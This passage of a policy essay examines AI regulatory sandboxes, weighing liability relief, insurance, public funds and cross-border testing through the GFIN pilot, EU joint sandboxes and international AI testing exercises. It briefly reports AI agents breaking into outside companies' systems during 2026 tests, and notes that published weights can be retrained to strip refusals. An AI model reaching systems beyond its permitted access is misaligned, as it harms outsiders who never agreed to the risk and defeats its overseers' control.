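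Because damages deter little in the worst cases, rules that apply before any harm occurs must provide more of the deterrence. If the same developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million. With a 10% chance that breaking a safety rule leads to such a fine, the expected cost is $60 million, 12 times the $5 million from liability. Protection from fines is therefore a larger concession than it looks, and the AI Act is right to make it depend on following the plan and the guidance. Waiving the safety rule would be worse, because it would remove the duty as well as the fine.

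### What relief could achieve

Legal relief could encourage developers to disclose near misses, which often nobody else knows about. Reporting one gives the regulator grounds for a fine and may give victims' lawyers useful evidence. The breaches of 2026 provide mixed evidence on how much the fear of these consequences discourages disclosure. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins without any promise of immunity, but a more cautious company could have kept quiet, because the victims Anthropic first contacted had noticed nothing. This is a good argument for protecting developers that report, but it does not follow that they should be excused from paying for the harm they report.

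Supporters claim legal certainty as a second benefit. Few precedents establish what counts as reasonable care in building a frontier model. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, academics and civil society experts who supported the original SB 813 argued that independent specialists could set strong standards and adapt them as the technology changed. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the bill, replied that a company can already show a court that it met a good standard, and that victims should not lose their rights when the standard is bad.

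The lawyers had an interest in keeping lawsuits possible, but their reply is convincing for large harms. A complete shield gives developers certainty by leaving victims to bear the loss. The version California enacted gives developers less certainty, but it lets a court consider whether the audit examined the fault that caused the harm.

Relief might also bring more developers into sandbox trials and give regulators better evidence. For catastrophic risks, that evidence would be limited. By the rule of three, a regulator would need 30,000 independent tests without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance of one was below 1 in 10,000 per test. Sandbox trials can still reveal weak safeguards and near misses. Lawsuits also produce evidence, because courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. Relief that ended cases early would cut off that source.

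### Moral hazard and uncompensated victims

The California Senate Judiciary Committee expected the original SB 813 to create moral hazard, in which people take more risks because others will bear the harm. Once certified, a developer would have had little financial reason to look for new dangers or do more than the certifier required. Companies using the product would have had a reason to avoid looking for dangers at all, because if they knew about one, an accident might count as intentional misconduct and end their protection.

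Supporters could answer that certification was meant to require "heightened care", a higher standard than negligence law sets, and that a careless developer could lose its certificate. This would work if the certifier watched developers closely and acted fast. But under the bill, protection depended only on whether the product was certified at the time of the injury, so a developer could have cut corners for months and stayed protected until the certifier noticed.

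Relief also leaves someone without compensation. Opponents of SB 813 gave the example of a certified armed drone that shoots down a passenger plane by accident. The passengers' families would have had no claim against the developer. The passengers would never have agreed to the risk, just as the outsiders whose systems AI agents reached during tests in 2026 had not.

This objection is weaker for catastrophes so large that the developer could not pay most victims. In the trillion-dollar example, full liability would cover at most 5% of the losses. A shield would still make victims worse off, but most of their losses would go uncompensated even if they kept the right to sue.

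### Narrower relief, insurance and public funds

A regulator could limit relief to breaches that participants report themselves. For example, it might promise not to fine them for breaches reported within 72 hours, the SANDBOX Act's deadline for reporting incidents. The promise would not cover deliberate or repeated breaches, or those the regulator discovered first. Victims could still sue, and the regulator could still stop the trial.

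This would encourage disclosure without removing the duty to pay for harm. Its main weakness is that victims could use the report to prove their case, so a developer facing a large claim might still stay silent. A law could bar the report from court but let victims prove the same facts with other evidence. That would make some claims harder to win, so it makes most sense for near misses, which have few victims or none.

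Compulsory insurance would address the developer's inability to pay. Suppose the law required the developer in the hypothetical case to insure against claims of up to $200 billion. The insurer's expected payout would be $20 million, so the premium would have to be at least that much, compared with the developer's current expected cost of $5 million. If the insurer could verify that a safety measure halved the risk, it could cut the premium by about $10 million. That saving would give the developer four times its current financial incentive to adopt the measure, but would still not cover the measure's $20 million price.

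Insurers would find such a policy very hard to price, because there are no past catastrophes of this kind to learn from. They would also depend on the same scarce evaluators as regulators. If an insurer covered a developer without checking its safety, the developer would have less reason to be careful. A single disaster could also bankrupt the insurer. Insurance is therefore more realistic for foreseeable losses in a sandbox trial, such as damage to an outside company's systems. A regulator could require it as a condition of entry, much as the FCA made one firm hold extra capital for the loans it might have to make.

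A government could also cap what the developer owes and pay the rest of the victims' losses from a public fund. With a cap of $10 billion in the trillion-dollar case, the developer's expected cost would fall from $5 million to $1 million, and the fund's would be $99 million. Victims would be much better off than under a shield, and probably better off than under full liability, since their compensation would not depend on a bankrupt company's assets. But the developer would have even less reason to prevent the disaster than under full liability.

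The government could restore some of that incentive by charging developers for the fund, and charging less to those whose safety measures an independent evaluator had verified. Like insurers, it would struggle to estimate the risk, and developers would lobby for low estimates. Even a charge based on a rough estimate would be better than none, because a cap without a charge would subsidise the developers of the most dangerous models.

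A sandbox authority could not create such a fund on its own. It could promise not to fine participants for breaches they report, require insurance for foreseeable damage, and leave containment rules and victims' claims unchanged. Some developers would consider that too little to justify a trial. The government could offer them more expert testing or secure facilities, at a known cost to its budget, before considering legal relief at the expense of people who had no say in the trial.

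## Can a national sandbox test a model that is deployed worldwide?

A national sandbox can test a model that people use worldwide, and regulators elsewhere can learn from the results. But the legal relief it grants applies only in its own country, and it may be unable to stop the model from causing harm abroad. Financial regulators have tried to run trials across several countries, but only two products reached live testing in the first two rounds. The EU has a better chance of making such trials work because its members share one law on AI.

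### Relief and control at the border

Suppose a national sandbox is testing Heron, the hypothetical office model, and the sandbox authority has promised not to fine the developer for breaches it reports within 72 hours. Heron sends a foreign company's customer list to someone with no right to it. The developer reports the leak in time, and the sandbox authority does not fine it. But the data protection authority in the foreign company's country has made no such promise and could fine the developer for the same leak, perhaps using the developer's own report as evidence. A developer with customers in 50 countries might therefore choose not to report breaches, even in a sandbox with generous terms.

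The authority could limit the trial to users in its own country. A developer can check billing and internet addresses, although some users will disguise their location. This keeps a faulty product away from most foreign users, but it doesn't stop an agent from reaching people or systems abroad. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 came from tests that had no customers.

A government's power to stop a model depends largely on where the developer is based. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off for everyone, and its home government may be able to force it to. A US order had this effect on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A regulator in a country where the developer only has customers could end its own trial and perhaps block the model locally, but users elsewhere could keep using it.

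### Downloadable models

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer then loses control over who uses the model, how much they use it and which version they have. It can take down its download page, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters and train it further to weaken its refusals.

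For a downloadable model, the useful part of a trial has to happen before the developer publishes the weights. Testers should retrain the model to remove its safeguards and then attack that version, because somebody will probably remove them after release. The developer could also first offer the model on its own servers for a few months. That would provide evidence from real users while the developer could still withdraw the model, though it would not show what people do with a modified copy.

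A published model is easier to test in one respect, because an authority doesn't need the developer's permission. A small country's regulator might never get deep access to a closed model, but it can download the same published file as everyone else and examine it without any filters. Authorities can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same version. If they find a serious fault, they can warn local hospitals and banks, but they can't stop a criminal who already has a copy from using it.

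### The financial regulators' global sandbox

The best evidence on cross-border trials comes from the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), a group of financial regulators and related bodies. It has over 70 members, according to the FCA's *Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN)*. One of its first projects, which its members called a global sandbox, was a scheme in which a firm could test one product in several countries.

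The pilot began in January 2019 with 17 regulators. GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing* (2020) reports that GFIN selected eight of the 44 applications and that none reached a live test. After six months, no firm had a testing plan that satisfied every country involved. Some products were not ready. Other firms lacked a local partner. Makers of compliance software often needed one because regulators would admit them only alongside a regulated financial company. Few large or international firms applied, possibly because they had only a month to apply or could not see what they would gain.

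Firms in the pilot had filed four to six applications on average, so GFIN then introduced a single form, a joint testing plan and a lead regulator for each firm. The results improved only slightly. The first full cohort opened in October 2020 with 23 regulators and received 38 applications. Nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing, according to GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022). It is unclear whether a second cohort followed.

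These changes left the differences between national rules in place. GFIN had told firms that it would not harmonise the rules, and firms struggled to meet the entry criteria of every regulator they wanted to work with. Only some regulators accepted firms without a licence. Some firms had applied to more than a dozen regulators. If five regulators each accepted half of all applicants and decided independently, only about 3% of applicants would satisfy all five. Real decisions are not independent, since a weak application is weak everywhere, but each added regulator still lowers a firm's chance of being accepted by all of them.

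The two successful trials are weak precedents for a frontier model. Bedrock AI tested a tool that searched companies' public disclosures for signs of crisis or misconduct. Its four regulators came from the Canadian provinces of Ontario, Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec, so the trial crossed only provincial borders. The Polish company BR-AG tested a system for reporting sustainability data. The Bank of Lithuania led that trial, with regulators from the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Bermuda. Both products were meant to help regulators do their work, and neither handled customers' savings. GFIN noted that products of this kind were easier to test across borders because many countries did not require a licence for them. Regulators therefore had little to waive in these trials.

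Even these trials were slow and hard to run. The cohort took about 14 months from the opening of applications to the end of testing. The regulators had not decided what would count as success in Bedrock's trial, and the firm had to turn its product into a supervision tool during the test. The regulators also lacked IT experts and data analysts, so the lead regulators had to fill the gap. These problems would be worse with a general-purpose model, which has many more possible measures of success and needs scarcer specialists.

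After the pilot, GFIN expected most future tests to run in one country after another instead of all at once. Five six-month tests in a row would take two and a half years, and by then a frontier model would be long out of date.

### Joint sandboxes in the EU

The AI Act applies in every EU member state, which removes part of GFIN's main obstacle. The rules the Commission adopted in November 2026 are also meant to make the sandboxes more alike. According to the preamble reproduced by Europalov, national authorities should select participants by common criteria and use templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member states' representatives. They should change a template only where a project strictly requires it.

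Member states can also set up a joint sandbox through a framework agreement, such as a memorandum of understanding. A start-up that wanted to sell a hiring tool in Sweden and Finland could then apply once and agree on one sandbox plan. In mid-2025, however, no state seemed to be planning a joint sandbox.

The preamble calls for mutual recognition of results, so Portuguese authorities should give some weight to a trial in Spain. But an exit report is not an approval, so they could still find the product unlawful. They may also have trouble reading the report. If the authority and participant publish it, it must be in an official EU language, but the preamble only encourages authorities to choose one that is widely understood.

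Countries also still differ in their liability law and in how they supervise other rules. For example, the AI Act does not specify whether the Portuguese data protection authority would have to respect a participant's protection from fines if only its Spanish counterpart had helped supervise the trial. A joint sandbox could reduce this uncertainty by involving both authorities from the start.

On 4 December 2026, the member states agreed a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes of all kinds. Agreements on cross-border sandboxes should set out in advance how authorities share responsibilities and which legal arrangements apply, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*. Although the recommendation is not binding, Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal for it as a quiet attempt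 to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The recommendation could help if several countries adopted the same model agreement, but each would still have to decide which of its own rules it was willing to relax.

### Choosing the most lenient authority

A company that can choose among 27 countries' sandboxes may choose the least stringent. The European Parliamentary Research Service warned in April 2026 about this risk and about member states' uneven resources. Mutual recognition makes the risk more serious, because a careless trial in one country would also count in the others.

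A company could benefit from weak supervision without looking for it. Suppose each authority has a one-in-ten chance of missing a serious fault, and a company that fails in one sandbox tries another. If it tries up to five, and the authorities make their mistakes independently, it has a 41% chance of getting a favourable exit report for a faulty product.

The common rules make it harder for a country to attract companies by lowering its entry requirements. Supervision could still be weaker in some countries, because authorities may differ in their expertise and in their willingness to end a trial that their government has advertised as a success. The Board and the Commission are supposed to evaluate the sandboxes, possibly with the help of an independent body. This could expose weak supervision, but some companies would already have used the results of their trials.

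The EU AI Act lets sandbox participants withhold exit reports from the Commission and the Board, so a company could show a good report from one country and not disclose a bad one from another. A register of applications, refusals and early closures, open to every sandbox authority, would make this much harder without revealing trade secrets.

The GFIN trials suggest that firms do not choose a regulator on leniency alone. In the first full cohort, the regulators of Britain, Singapore, Hong Kong, Abu Dhabi and Dubai received the most applications, between 18 and 30 each out of 38. All five are major financial centres, so the firms were probably following their customers. A payment firm normally needs a licence wherever it sells, so a lenient regulator in a small market is of little use to it. But a frontier developer has more freedom to choose, because it can test a model in one country and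 release it in many others without asking permission. Within the EU, the AI Office's exclusive supervision largely removes the choice of regulator for chatbots whose developer also made the model.

### Joint tests of models in several countries

Governments have found it easier to test models together than to supervise trials together. In 2024 they set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which held joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025 and published a third in July 2025. AISI says the purpose is to refine best practice for testing advanced AI. No country had to waive a rule or decide whether to allow a release, so the exercises avoided the legal differences that had held up the financial trials.

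The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A single national sandbox would be a poor guide to how models perform across languages. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of dangerous requests in English and 6% in Swahili. An English-language trial in London would measure a failure rate of 1%. If a tenth of dangerous requests worldwide were in Swahili and the rest in English, the worldwide rate would be 1.5%, and Swahili speakers would account for 40% of the failures.

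A model may score differently in two languages even if it behaves the same in both, because a translator made a request sound less harmful or an automated judge misread an answer. Testers therefore need people who know the language to check both the questions and the scoring. Kenya's participation would be valuable for this reason even if another country had more computing power.

The third exercise tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Results for agents are especially hard to compare between laboratories because they depend on the agent's tools,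 time limit and surrounding software. If one institute lets an agent work for an hour and another for a day, they may reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Joint testing gives institutes a chance to find and remove such differences.

In December 2025, the members met in San Diego and changed the network's name and mandate, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the UK coordinates it. The network has also published a document on best practice. AISI lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States.

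The new name is more accurate, since the network develops measurements and has no authority over developers. American support would matter a great deal because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in the United States. But the country does not appear on the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises, so membership may not mean full involvement in the tests.

### What other countries can reuse

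Test methods are the easiest part of a trial to share. An authority can reuse another country's instructions, scoring rules and software without adopting its law. Secret test questions are harder to share, because each additional country that holds them raises the risk of a leak, and developers might then train their models on the answers.

Regulators in other countries can also use a sandbox's results if the exit report identifies the exact version, tools, safeguards and languages tested. Heron's resistance to a particular attack should be much the same in Canada as in France, provided the developer supplies the same version and safeguards. The accuracy of its clinical notes might differ, because doctors use different languages and abbreviations. A Canadian regulator could accept the French result for the attack and repeat only the test of clinical notes.

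Incident reports may be the most valuable information to share, because a failure in one trial is a warning to every country where the same model is in use. Suppose ten countries each run a trial of 300,000 conversations, and the model has a serious failure once in a million conversations. Each country has about a 26% chance of seeing the failure, but together they have a 95% chance, and on average they will see it three times. An authority might dismiss one case as a fluke, but three similar reports from different countries would be harder to ignore.

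The developer will share such reports more willingly if foreign authorities cannot use them to impose fines. Countries that exchange reports could agree not to fine a developer based on a report it volunteered in another country's sandbox. Those countries could still order repairs, and victims could still sue.

Waivers are harder to extend to other countries, because another country may consider the suspended rule essential or not have it at all. Liability relief is harder still, because a sandbox authority has no good reason to give up the legal claims of people in a country whose government never agreed to the trial. Each government must also decide for itself whether to allow a product on its market, since the risks a model poses may depend on, for example, how well the country's hospitals are defended.

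A workable international trial would therefore share one set of tests and let each country make its own legal decision. An authority with access to strong evaluators could run the main trial, while others added tests in their own languages and received the exit report. The developer would not have to repeat the expensive tests in every country. Large developers, which were mostly absent from the GFIN pilot, might also be more willing to take part because one trial would help them in several markets.

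### Developers in countries that take no part

A developer can ignore these arrangements if its government doesn't take part and it sees no benefit in volunteering. China, for example, is not one of the testing network's ten members. Other governments can still impose conditions on foreign companies that want to sell in their markets. The AI Act, for instance, applies to providers outside the EU that place their models on the EU market. This gives the EU influence over a developer that wants paying European customers, but much less over one that publishes its weights and has no staff or revenue in Europe.

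National authorities can also supervise the organisations that use a foreign model. A Norwegian hospital that runs a downloaded model is subject to Norwegian law wherever the developer is based. A sandbox could test the hospital's product in the usual way, and the regulator could stop the hospital from using it. Existing sandboxes work mostly with such organisations, so they need little redesign.

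Developers that do take part may reasonably complain that they lose months while competitors elsewhere release similar models, and the complaint becomes stronger as other companies catch up. A national trial cannot prevent those releases, but some of its findings can protect people from models that nobody tested. If a model in a sandbox discovers a flaw in widely used hospital software, repairing the flaw stops every other model from exploiting it.
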